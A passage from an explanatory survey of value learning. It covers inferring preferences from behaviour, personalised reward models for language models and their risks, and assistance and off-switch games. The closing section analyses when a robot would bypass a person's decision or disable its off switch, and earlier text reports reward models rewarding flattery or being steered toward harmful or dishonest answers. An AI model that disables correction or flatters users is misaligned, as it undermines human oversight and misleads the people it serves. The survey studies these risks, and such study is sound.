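| Whatever action he in fact takes | He takes the action with the highest immediate reward |

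More observations of the man can't help, because the accounts predict the same behaviour in every possible situation. Asking him about his values doesn't help either, because his answer is also behaviour, and a man who always acts against his own values would give misleading answers too.

Preferring simpler explanations does not settle what the man values. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. A program that describes the man's behaviour needs only a few extra lines to produce the explanation that he values nothing. Reversing both his values and his planner takes similarly few lines, so the explanation that he hates the charity is almost exactly as simple as the explanation that he supports it.

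They also conjecture, with informal arguments, that the explanation most people would accept is more complex than these strange ones, because it has to specify his biases in detail. Even without this conjecture, simplicity isn't enough to identify his values, since it can't distinguish a set of values from its opposite.

An example shows how much the inference depends on the prior. Suppose an observer starts out undecided about whether the man likes or dislikes the charity. If the man is rational, he donates in a given month with probability 0.9 if he likes it and 0.1 if he dislikes it. If he is perverse, these probabilities are reversed.

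| Donations seen | Probability that he likes the charity, if the prior probability that he is rational is 0.5 | The same, if that prior is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 3 or more | 0.50 | 0.95 |

The donations can never raise the probability above 0.95. After many of them, the only remaining doubt is whether he is perverse, and they provide no evidence about that.

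Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility that a machine could learn values. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must share assumptions beyond what they observe and a preference for simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions", and a machine would need some of them too.

### What psychology can add

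Few people would seriously believe that the man donates because he hates the charity. An animal that reliably did the opposite of what it wanted would not survive long, unless it also wanted what was bad for it. The difficult cases involve ordinary human weaknesses, where psychology can suggest which planners are realistic.

Suppose an extra half hour in bed is worth 4 to a woman and the benefits of a morning run are worth 9. She counts anything that isn't immediate at 40% of its value. In the evening, both options lie in the future, so the run wins by 3.6 to 1.6 and she sets her alarm. In the morning, the extra time in bed is immediate but the benefits of the run still come later, so staying in bed wins by 4 to 3.6 and she turns the alarm off.

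A learner that assumed people make only random mistakes would see one choice for the run and one against it, and might conclude that she was nearly indifferent. If the learner's hypotheses included a bias towards the present, one set of values would explain both choices. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who inferred biases like this together with people's preferences. Another approach first assumes that people are close to rational, then learns how they depart from rationality.

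Some researchers assume instead that people make the best use of limited time and attention, which could explain many apparent biases as sensible shortcuts. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this approach would be extremely hard to work out in practice. They also object that treating biases as ideal for our ancestors' environment wrongly assumes that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

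Psychologists can show that the woman's choices follow this pattern, but calling her morning choice a mistake requires a further judgment. She might say that she really wants to run, or that she sets the alarm out of guilt and really wants to sleep. People also sometimes disagree about what counts as rational. In a study by Slovic and Tversky, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

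A wrong assumption about how people choose may go unnoticed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the method still returns a definite reward function, but this may not be the person's real one.

### When the observer and the person see different situations

People also simplify the situations they face and may leave out something the observer considers obvious. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who wants coffee and would much rather go to a bakery than to a fast food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard, and the only way in is through a building she doesn't realise is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who knows the building is unlocked concludes that she prefers the restaurant.

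To avoid this mistake, the observer has to infer Alice's rewards together with her picture of how the situation works.

Rane and colleagues tested this in simple mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Some blocks had gaps a person could walk through, but not everyone noticed them. In the hardest case, a simulated person preferred the pink goal but didn't notice the gaps. She went to the pink goal in the one maze where she could reach it without them, and to the yellow goal in the other two.

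A standard learner saw an agent go to the yellow goal in two mazes and the pink goal in a third, and confidently concluded that she preferred yellow. A learner that also inferred what she had noticed concluded, correctly, that she preferred pink. If she thought the pink goal was out of reach in the first two mazes, only the third revealed her preference.

The researchers also asked 100 people to judge these paths. In the hardest case, 70% correctly said that the person preferred pink, and at least 98% were right in each of the other three. People's answers correlated at 0.97 with the learner that inferred both things and at 0.76 with the standard one, though these correlations rest on only four cases. The instructions also told participants that people might overlook the gaps, so the experiment shows that people can allow for a different picture of the situation when prompted, but not how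 often they do so unprompted.

Ignoring such differences can hurt a learner's performance more when people plan far ahead. Rane and colleagues give an upper limit on the loss in performance that is proportional to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps if it comes one step later. Increasing $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.9 raises this factor from 2 to 90.

The researchers knew exactly what a person might overlook in the mazes, but real situations have far more possibilities. Someone who doesn't apply for a benefit may not have heard of it, may think she isn't eligible or may not want it. A follow-up paper, *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024), argues that people and machines must share concepts before anyone can try to align their values. The maze results seem to support a weaker conclusion, since the successful learner worked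 out the person's picture of the maze and her preferences at the same time.

### Values that never show in behaviour

Even a perfect interpretation of everything someone does would leave out most of what they care about. De Font-Reaulx, for example, doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom but has never had occasion to show it. People also haven't shown by their actions how they would feel about a catastrophe that has never happened. He calls the task of predicting such values the "value generalization problem". It becomes more pressing as AI systems become able to cause a wider range of outcomes.

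Statistical methods can predict whether someone will like an unfamiliar song, but they need data on similar people or similar songs. Methods that extend judgments to similar actions have the same limitation. Yet de Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom. He can infer this without having seen the cousin near a scorpion, by assuming that the cousin values health and knows that scorpions sting.

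His proposal is to infer values from other values. Many things matter to people because of their effects on something else. If $r(o)$ is the value of an outcome $o$ for its own sake, its total value is

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

The impact of $o$ on another outcome $x$ is the difference that $o$ makes to the expected value of $x$, according to the person's own beliefs:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{Impact}(o,x) ={}& \big[V(x)P(x \mid o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x \mid o)\big] \\ &- \big[V(x)P(x \mid \neg o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x \mid \neg o)\big]\end{aligned}$$

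Suppose a woman called Miriam values having flu at −100 and not having it at 0. She believes that vaccination cuts her risk from 0.3 to 0.1. With the vaccine, the expected value is −100 × 0.1 = −10, and without it, −100 × 0.3 = −30. Vaccination is therefore worth +20 to her, even if she doesn't value it for its own sake. Her beliefs make a large difference:

| What Miriam believes | Risk of flu without the vaccine | Risk with it | Value of vaccination to her |
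|---|---|---|---|
| The vaccine works well | 0.3 | 0.1 | +20 |
| She is already immune | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The vaccine does nothing | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| The vaccine can cause flu | 0.3 | 0.4 | −10 |

A learner can also infer values from actions. If Miriam values the time and discomfort of vaccination at −5 and still gets vaccinated to reduce her probability of catching flu by 0.2, she must value flu at −25 or worse. The learner could use this to predict how she would feel about a new treatment or an infected colleague.

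The probabilities have to describe causes, not just correlations. People in poor health may be more likely both to get vaccinated and to catch flu, which would make the vaccine look harmful. De Font-Reaulx therefore says a full version should calculate what would happen if someone brought the outcome about.

The formula also needs a small change for longer chains, where it can count the same benefit twice. Suppose a clinic's decision to open on Saturdays raises the chance that Miriam gets vaccinated from 0.5 to 0.8. Her risk of flu then falls from 0.20 to 0.14, which is worth 6. But the formula gives vaccination a value of +20 and not being vaccinated a value of −20, so it values the Saturday opening at 12. Adding up only the effects on things that matter for their own sake, in this case flu, gives the correct value of 6.

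De Font-Reaulx thinks that researchers have overlooked these links between values because they represent values with utility functions. A utility function can record that Miriam values both getting vaccinated and not having flu, but not that she values one because of the other. A learner with only this record would still think she wanted the vaccine after she became immune.

This criticism applies less to inverse reinforcement learning than he suggests. Ramachandran and Amir's method already separates the reward of a situation from the value of an action that leads to it, as with the student who revises. If the learner's model of the world includes flu, the method can explain vaccination as a way to avoid it. The proposal adds a way to infer the value of outcomes that played no part in the observed behaviour. It also has the same ambiguity as the bus example, because we can't tell from Miriam's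 choice alone whether she cares about flu or about being vaccinated.

### Where the proposal reaches its limits

People value some things for their own sake. A man may keep a promise to a friend who has died, even though nobody will know and nothing else depends on it. The whole value of keeping the promise is then in $r(o)$. Because $r(o)$ is an input to the formula, the learner has to estimate it from other evidence, such as how the man treats promises to the living.

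De Font-Reaulx denies that human values are irreducibly complex. The instrumental links make many of them predictable, but how complex the rest are depends on how many things people value for their own sake. He cites extensive evidence from neuroscience that the brain calculates expected value, which is compatible with either a short list of basic values or a very long one. The method seems most reliable for things like scorpions and catastrophes, which threaten what almost everyone values. It would probably help less with disputes about loyalty, fairness or tradition.

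False beliefs create a different problem. Suppose a woman values smoking at 10 for the pleasure it gives her and values serious illness at −1,000. She thinks smoking raises her risk of illness by 0.001, so for her it is worth 10 − 1 = 9. If the true increase is 0.1, it would be worth 10 − 100 = −90 by her own values. Both figures follow from the formula, but it doesn't determine which one an assistant should act on. De Font-Reaulx discusses a similar smoker and leaves the question open.

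The learner may also not know what the person believes. If Miriam refuses the vaccine because she thinks it can cause flu, a learner that assumes she knows the facts will conclude that she doesn't mind flu. It will then wrongly predict her other choices that affect her chance of catching it. Behaviour alone can't always correct the mistake. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much an agent's behaviour reveals about its beliefs about the world and treats those beliefs, like the agent's rewards, as only partly identifiable.

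A learner that is uncertain about someone's beliefs should average its predictions of what they will do, not only the values they might hold. Suppose there is a 70% chance that Miriam thinks the vaccine works well and values it at +20, and a 30% chance that she thinks it can cause flu and values it at −10. A learner that used only the average value, 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = +11, would predict that she will almost certainly get vaccinated. But if she acts on her beliefs, there is a 30% chance that she will refuse.

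No experiment has yet tested the proposal as a whole. De Font-Reaulx first presented it at a 2023 workshop as a philosophical argument with a formula. Researchers could usefully test it by asking people about their basic values and beliefs, using the formula to predict their views on unfamiliar outcomes, and comparing the results with predictions based on similarity.

### Learning what a value means and how much it counts

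Some recent work uses separate evidence to learn what each value means, so less has to be inferred from a person's choices. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) divide the task into two steps. The learner first uses comparisons from experts, such as which of two car journeys is more sustainable, to learn a score for each value. It then observes an individual's choices and infers how much weight that person gives to each value.

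In one example, a traveller chooses between a short route through a congested city and a longer one by motorway. The scores are negative because the time and fuel a route uses count against it.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total if efficiency has a weight of 2 and sustainability a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The traveller gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability but still chooses the motorway, because it saves a lot of fuel relative to the extra time it takes. We can't infer the exact weights from this choice, because anyone who gives efficiency less than about 2.7 times the weight of sustainability would make the same choice. The weights also depend on the units, so measuring time in minutes instead of hours would change them without changing anyone's values.

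Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use neural networks for both steps and extend the method to sequences of decisions. They evaluate it in two simulations, one about firefighting and one based on Shanghai's road network. The road network is a difficult case because the values are correlated. If the fastest route is usually also the most sustainable, it is hard to tell from a driver's choices whether speed or sustainability matters more to them.

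The separation makes the learner's task easier, since it has to estimate only a few weights for each person. It could also help in a case like the bus journey, because the experts' comparisons show what makes a journey good without relying on the traveller's own choices. But the method assumes that people choose rationally by their own values, so it doesn't address Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. It also assumes that everyone in a group means roughly the same thing by each value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail, since some people think fairness means an equal share of the work and others think it means balanced give and take. If two coworkers care equally about fairness but disagree in this way, the learner may wrongly infer from their choices that one cares about it more.

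## Fitting language models to individual users

Developers of language models mostly have comparisons, in which someone picks the better of two answers to a question. They rarely have experts to score answers on each value. They use the comparisons to train a reward model, a function that scores answers by how much people would approve of them, and then train the language model to give high-scoring answers. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback.

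### One score for everyone

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to question $x$, the probability that someone prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}$$

This is the logistic choice rule again, with scores in place of utilities. Training adjusts the scores to make people's choices as probable as possible. If 70% of people prefer $A$, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

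The formula allows for noise, but it treats a divided population the same as an undecided one. Suppose half of all users always choose detailed answers and the other half always choose short ones. The best-fitting gap is zero, as if everyone had chosen at random. Training a language model on these scores favors neither style, so the model can't reliably satisfy either group. If 70% of users chose detailed answers and 30% chose short ones, the model would learn to give everyone detailed answers.

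Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, warn that pooling people's comparisons can do harm. Each comparison counts once, however much it matters to the person making it, so a majority with a weak preference can outvote a minority that would suffer badly from the result.

### A hidden vector for each user

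Poddar and colleagues' method, variational preference learning (VPL), gives each user a hidden vector $z$, a list of numbers that represents whatever makes that user's preferences different from other people's. Nobody has to decide in advance what the numbers mean, and the method needs no information about a user's age, politics or background.

The learner starts with the same prior over $z$ for every user, a normal distribution centred on zero. A neural network called an encoder takes a few of the user's comparisons and produces an approximate posterior for $z$, with a mean and a variance for each number in $z$. The reward model takes $z$ as an extra input, so the same answer can have different scores for different users. To score a new answer for a user, the learner draws values of $z$ from that user's posterior.

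Suppose $z$ has only two possible values, one for users who like detail and one for users who like brevity. The two kinds of user are equally common, and each user chooses their preferred style 90% of the time.

| Times a user has chosen the detailed answer | Probability that she likes detail | Forecast that she chooses detail next | Shared model's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
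| 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.50 |

With a long vector and a large neural network, exact Bayesian updating would mean averaging over every possible $z$, which is too expensive. Variational inference looks instead for the best approximation of a simple form. If $D$ is the user's set of comparisons and $q(z \mid D)$ is the approximate posterior, training maximises

$$E_{q(z \mid D)}\big[\log P(A \succ B \mid x, z)\big] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid D)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

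The first term rewards accurate predictions of the user's choices. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior $p(z)$. Like partial pooling, this penalty keeps the model from drawing strong conclusions about a user from very little data.

Poddar and colleagues report that their reward models outperformed existing methods by 10–25% on two language tasks with conflicting user preferences. They also used the uncertainty about $z$ to choose informative questions, so new users had to make fewer comparisons.

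### When the model ignores the user

The penalty can also lead the model to ignore $z$ altogether. Suppose $z$ is a single number and $\lambda$ is 1. Describing a user by a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, instead of the prior, adds a penalty of 0.82 units of log probability. If this description raises the probability of each of her choices from 0.5 to 0.9, the gain is 0.59 per choice, so two comparisons are enough to outweigh the penalty. If it raises the probability only to 0.6, the gain is 0.18 per choice, and it takes five comparisons.

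When the gain is too small, every user's posterior stays close to the prior and the model becomes a shared reward model again, a failure called posterior collapse. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found this in VPL. On a simple dataset about pets, VPL separated users with different preferences. On more complex data, with two or four kinds of user and many different questions, it placed all users in a single cluster. Kim and Kim attribute the collapse to noisy feedback and to powerful reward models, which can predict most choices from the text alone.

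They tested for collapse by inventing for each user an opposite who made the reverse choice in every comparison. In a working model, the mean of $z$ for the opposite user had roughly the same size and the opposite sign, whereas in a collapsed model it was the same for both users, so the model had learned nothing from the user's choices. To reduce collapse, they trained the encoder to produce these opposite means, and they report less collapse and better predictions.

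### Shared styles with personal weights

Another remedy is to describe users by how they weight a few styles that everyone shares. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, learn a separate score $\phi_k$ for each style, such as conciseness or formality. User $u$'s reward is then a weighted sum, as in the models of driving dilemmas:

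$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_k w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

Variational reward factorization (VRF) first turns each of a user's comparisons into a normal distribution, then combines these distributions, giving more weight to the less uncertain ones. It compares the result with a distribution for each style and gives more weight to the styles that are closer to it. The styles come from everyone's data, so a new user doesn't have to supply evidence about what conciseness is.

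VRF also makes more cautious forecasts when the style scores conflict. Suppose a short answer beats a long one by 2 points on conciseness and loses by 2 on warmth. For a user with weights of 0.9 on conciseness and 0.1 on warmth, the weighted gap is 1.6, and the ordinary formula gives a probability of 0.83 that she prefers the short answer. VRF divides the gap by a factor that grows with the conflict between the scores, which lowers the forecast to 0.78.

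Lee and colleagues compared VRF with other methods on three datasets. The table shows the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly, averaged over users it had trained on and new users.

| Dataset | Shared Bradley–Terry model | VPL | VRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM: simulated users with very diverse preferences | 90.4 | 86.6 | 95.3 |
| TL;DR: people's choices between summaries | 60.9 | 57.7 | 62.9 |
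| PRISM: people's choices between answers in conversations | 60.1 | 59.2 | 61.8 |

VPL did worse than the shared model on all three datasets, perhaps because of posterior collapse. VRF did best, but its advantage over the shared model was only about two points on each of the datasets from real people. Without the adjustment for disagreement between styles, VRF's accuracy on PRISM dropped to 58.2%, below the shared model's.

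The gain in calibration on PRISM was clearer. The average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy was about 8 percentage points for the shared model and 3 for VRF. A system that has to decide when to defer to its user may benefit more from better calibration than from a two-point gain in accuracy.

A method that predicts known users' choices well may do worse with new users. In the most diverse PersonalLLM setting, PReF, which gives each user a single best estimate of the weights, predicted 94.4% of choices by known users but only 81.1% of choices by new ones. VRF predicted about 95% of choices for both groups.

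### Steering a model with examples

A reward model can also learn a standard from examples when it is used, without retraining. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) trained a model that can read dozens of example comparisons before it judges a new pair of answers. It outputs a forecast and a measure of confidence, which together define a beta distribution over the probability that the first answer is better. Under the prior, every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

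They prove that, with $N$ examples, the forecast that minimises the training loss gives the preferred answer a probability of

$$\frac{N+\lambda}{N+2\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is again the strength of the penalty for leaving the prior. If $\lambda$ is 1, this is the same as the earlier formula for a learner who has met $N$ rules, all of the same type. The forecast is 0.67 with one example and 0.90 with eight, and never reaches certainty. Hong and colleagues' chosen model used a $\lambda$ of 0.1, which allows a forecast of 0.92 after one example.

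On RM-Bench, a test of general answer quality, the model's accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. An ordinary fixed reward model scored 70.2% without any examples. Matching that score therefore took 64 examples, far more than most users provide. Participants in PRISM, for instance, had fewer than six conversations each on average.

### When other users' data help

If each user supplies little data, the model has to learn mostly from other people's data. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) proves when this works for models that give each user personal weights on shared features.

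If every user gives warmth and detail equal weight, their choices reveal only the sum of the two, so the learner can't tell whether people like an answer because it is warm or because it is detailed. A user who cared only about warmth would help the learner separate the two effects. Under Kang's condition, users' weights must vary enough to reveal every feature difference that could change which answer is best for someone, but they don't need to vary in ways that never affect the best answer.

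Kang measures success by regret, the total loss from giving users answers other than their favourites. When users are diverse enough, the regret of a simple learner that keeps refitting its model never exceeds a fixed limit. Without that diversity, every learner in a broad class has regret that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions. At that rate, going from a thousand interactions to a million doubles the regret.

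The theorem shows that disagreement between users, which a shared model treats as noise, makes it possible to learn personal models. But it assumes that everyone's weights are stable and that each user's best answer is better than the next by a clear margin. Moral dilemmas often violate both assumptions, as the kidney studies showed. Kang's simulation also ran for 400,000 rounds with only ten users, or about 40,000 comparisons per user. Kang acknowledges that experiments have had conflicting results on whether personalised models beat shared ones.

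### How far personal models fall short

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, April 2026) is a harder test built from questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. Each question came with a list of what the person who asked it wanted from an answer. The language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met these criteria and one that avoided them, producing 2,830 pairs. Human raters gave the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the personal criteria and the second kind about 1.5. Both kinds scored above 4 for general quality.

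Without any information about the user, the best system chose the right answer 72–76% of the time, depending on the topic. VPL was right 58–67% of the time. When Gemini 3 Flash was given the user's criteria, it was right 98–99% of the time. The difficulty seems to be working out what someone wants, just as newcomers in *NormGym* mostly struggled to discover a norm rather than to follow it.

Adding the user's past questions to the input made general reward models worse. They did better when a second model first used that history to predict the user's criteria for the current question.

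Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, but it also wrote the answers, so it may have recognised its own way of meeting the criteria. The rejected answers were rated about half a point lower for helpfulness, so a model could often pick the right answer without knowing the user. VPL had no series of comparisons to learn from because the benchmark has only one question per user. Stronger language models have since appeared.

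People can reveal their preferences much faster if a system asks the right questions. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of food advice and image generation with 960 participants. In the food task, a system generated 20 possible answers to a question such as what to cook for dinner. At each step it showed the participant the answer that looked best so far and the rival that could still prove better by the largest margin. The participant's choice ruled out every set of weights that would have predicted the opposite choice.

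Participants judging by their own taste preferred the system's final choice to the language model's default answer 79% of the time after five comparisons and 86% after ten. With randomly chosen comparisons, these figures were 73% and 77%. Each group had only 120 participants, so chance could account for much of the difference between the two methods. But both did far better than an answer picked at random, which participants preferred to the default 44% of the time.

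The method is fast because it assumes that people never choose inconsistently. This assumption is reasonable for choices about dinner but risky for moral questions. If someone departed from her usual view in 14% of her answers, a typical rate for the controversial kidney cases, she would have a 78% chance of doing so at least once in ten answers. A single such answer can lead the method to rule out her true weights.

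### How much of this is ethics?

Most of these results concern tastes, such as a preference for spicy food or short summaries. These are values only in a weak sense, and predicting them well is little evidence of whether a model could learn someone's views on euthanasia. The PRISM dataset comes closer to covering such views. *EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as guided by values and controversy, with 1,500 participants from 75 countries.

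Zhang and colleagues tested several methods on PRISM participants who were not in the training data. A shared model predicted about 57% of their choices and VPL about 58%. Zhang and colleagues' own method predicted 58.5% or 60.2%, depending on the underlying language model. Random guessing would get 50%, and the margins of error were between 1.5 and 2 points. Personalisation therefore helps only slightly on PRISM, the dataset with the most disagreement about values.

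Even these figures reflect preferences about style as well as ethics. Someone who prefers one of two answers about abortion may agree with that answer's conclusion or may just like its tone. A better test would compare answers that differ in moral position but not in style.

*EpiPersona* also addresses new situations, by trying to separate a person's lasting traits from what a particular conversation calls for. To do this, it matches each past choice to one of a set of types that all users share. When a new conversation was unlike the user's earlier ones, its accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points, compared with 14 and 18 for two methods that describe the user in words. A model of someone's moral views needs this kind of stability because it may have to use their views on immigration to predict their views on assisted dying.

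Hong and colleagues tested their model on pairs of human-written answers to moral dilemmas. They gave it example comparisons about safety, with the preference reversed in some, and checked whether it reversed its judgments on the dilemmas at the same rate. If 30% of the examples were reversed, the ideal model would follow the reversed preference on 30% of the dilemmas. The average error was 10 percentage points with eight examples and 8 points with 64.

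This shows that examples can shift a model's moral judgments by degrees, but it doesn't test whether a model can learn an individual's morality, because the researchers created the disagreement by reversing labels. A learner that treated the reversed examples as one person's occasional slips would follow the majority of examples in every dilemma. That may be the right response to that person, but it would do badly on this test.

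### Should personalisation have limits?

The main argument for personalisation is that it is fairer. Poddar and colleagues object that a small group of AI researchers currently chooses the values that language models follow, and that shared models neglect minorities. A user planning a funeral may reasonably want advice based on her religious obligations, even if most people don't share them.

Critics worry that approval is a poor guide to what is good for the user. Suppose that 80% of the time, a man chooses an answer that agrees with him over one that doesn't. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the agreeing answer scores 1.39 points higher, whether or not he is right. Standard accuracy tests wouldn't reveal a problem, because a perfect model of the preferences of someone who enjoys flattery should give flattering answers high scores.

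Personalisation could also entrench prejudice. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns that a reward model trained only on a user's past feedback may overfit to earlier judgments and amplify extreme preferences. The way language models use rewards makes this more likely. If someone chooses a hostile answer about immigrants over a neutral one 60% of the time, the hostile answer scores higher, and a system that always picks the highest-scoring answer will give it every time.

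Fitting a model to one user's values may harm other people. When Hong and colleagues' examples favoured more harmful or dishonest answers, their model followed that preference in up to 89% of new cases. The fixed reward models they compared it with could not be steered this way, which makes them less adaptable but harder to misuse. Respecting a user's values seems a much stronger reason to adapt advice about her own funeral than to help her deceive a business partner.

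Most people on both sides want some personalisation, within limits. In 2023 Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues titled a paper on its risks, and on policies for managing them, "Personalisation within bounds". *One Adapts to Any* suggests two technical ways to set such bounds. Developers could add a term during training that keeps personal rewards within an acceptable range, or combine each personal reward model with a shared safety model that filters or constrains unsafe answers.

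Training a user's personal model towards a shared one can behave quite differently from filtering its outputs. Suppose the personal model gives an insulting joke 3 points and a harmless one 1 point, while the shared model gives them −1 and 1. If training moves the personal scores halfway towards the shared ones, both jokes score 1. If the user's score for the insulting joke were 5, it would end up with 2 points and still rank above the harmless one. A filter that blocks insults would remove it however high the user's score.

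Pulling scores towards the average weakens unusual moral convictions as well as unusual prejudices. A pacifist's objection to weapons research would shrink by the same fraction as a bigot's taste for insults, because the calculation depends only on how far each differs from the shared scores. A filter can treat them differently, but someone has to decide what counts as harm. A definition limited to serious harms that nearly everyone condemns would let through flattery and a good deal of prejudice, while a broader one would start to settle questions on which people reasonably disagree, which personalisation was supposed to avoid.

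The user profile itself also creates risks that neither bound addresses. Zhang and colleagues point out that a representation learned from someone's choices may encode political beliefs or health conditions that the person never disclosed. Others could use it for covert surveillance, or to write persuasive messages that target the person's psychological weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping these representations on the user's own device or adding statistical noise to protect privacy. They also plan to release their method under a licence that forbids targeted manipulation and monitoring, although people who ignore the licence could still misuse the method.

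## Acting on values learned with uncertainty

A system that has learned something about a person's values usually has to act before it is sure of them. Suppose a woman tells her software assistant to clear her Friday afternoon, which includes a weekly call with her brother. Based on her past behaviour, the assistant assigns a probability of 0.8 to the hypothesis that she values free time most, in which case cancelling the call is worth +10 to her. It assigns 0.2 to the hypothesis that she values family most, in which case cancelling is worth −20. Keeping the call is worth 0 either way.

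If the assistant acted on its best guess alone, it would value cancelling at +10 and have no reason to ask her first. Averaging over both hypotheses gives cancelling an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4. If the assistant asks and she answers honestly, it will cancel only when she wants it to, which raises the expected value to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Asking therefore adds 8 − 4 = 4, and the assistant should ask unless the inconvenience to her outweighs that gain.

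| Probability that she puts free time first | Cancel without asking | Ask first | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −14 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.50 | −5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 |

The question is worth most at 0.67, where cancelling and doing nothing are equally good, rather than at 0.5, where the assistant is most uncertain about her. Even a question that would teach the assistant a lot about someone's values is worth nothing if the assistant would do the same thing whatever the answer.

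Unreliable answers are worth less. If she answers correctly 90% of the time, asking first is worth 6.8. If she is right less than two-thirds of the time, the question is worthless, because the assistant would do better to cancel even when she says no.

Asking also matters less when she can easily undo a mistake. Suppose she loses 2 by restoring a cancelled call and 0.5 by answering a question. Cancelling and telling her afterwards is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6, slightly more than the 7.5 from asking first.

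### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave this kind of cooperation a mathematical form, now usually called an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter $\theta$ that only the person knows. Both know the prior over $\theta$, and the robot updates its belief as it watches what the person does. Together they try to maximise

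$$E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at time $t$, $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are the person's and the robot's actions, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The robot doesn't adopt the person's desires as its own. If it sees someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to bring them coffee, not to want coffee itself.

Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them, but in an assistance game they have a reason to teach the robot. In one example, a person values each paperclip at $\theta$ and each staple at $1-\theta$. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

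Suppose $\theta$ is 0.51. Two paperclips are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1.00. But if she makes two paperclips, a robot that starts with a uniform prior and assumes she is only maximising the value of her own output will conclude only that $\theta$ is above 0.5. It will make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 and shows the robot that she values the two about equally, so it makes 50 of each, worth 50.

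### A reason to accept correction

The same reasoning can give a machine a reason to let people switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to stop it. Let $U$ be the action's value to the person and $\pi(U)$ the probability that she lets it go ahead. The robot's incentive to wait is

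$$\Delta = E[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{E[U],\,0\}$$

If she always decides correctly, $\Delta$ is never negative, because she stops only actions that would have been bad for her. In the calendar example, it is 8 − 4 = 4. If the robot is certain of $U$, it gains nothing by waiting for a perfectly rational person, and it loses by waiting for one who sometimes makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that when people are not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want.

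Uncertainty isn't always enough to make the assistant defer. If the woman with the calendar is right less than two-thirds of the time, $\Delta$ becomes negative and the assistant does better by bypassing her. This is sometimes the right result, since a self-driving car shouldn't let a toddler stop it on the way to preschool. But a machine that underestimates people's judgment will apply the same reasoning to competent adults.

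In the simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so designers also can't solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible. Excessive uncertainty reduced the robot's usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. The model also assumes that the robot can learn what the person wants only from her decision. A robot with another way to find out might disable the switch, learn what she wants and then decide for itself.

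### Assistants that ask and learn from corrections

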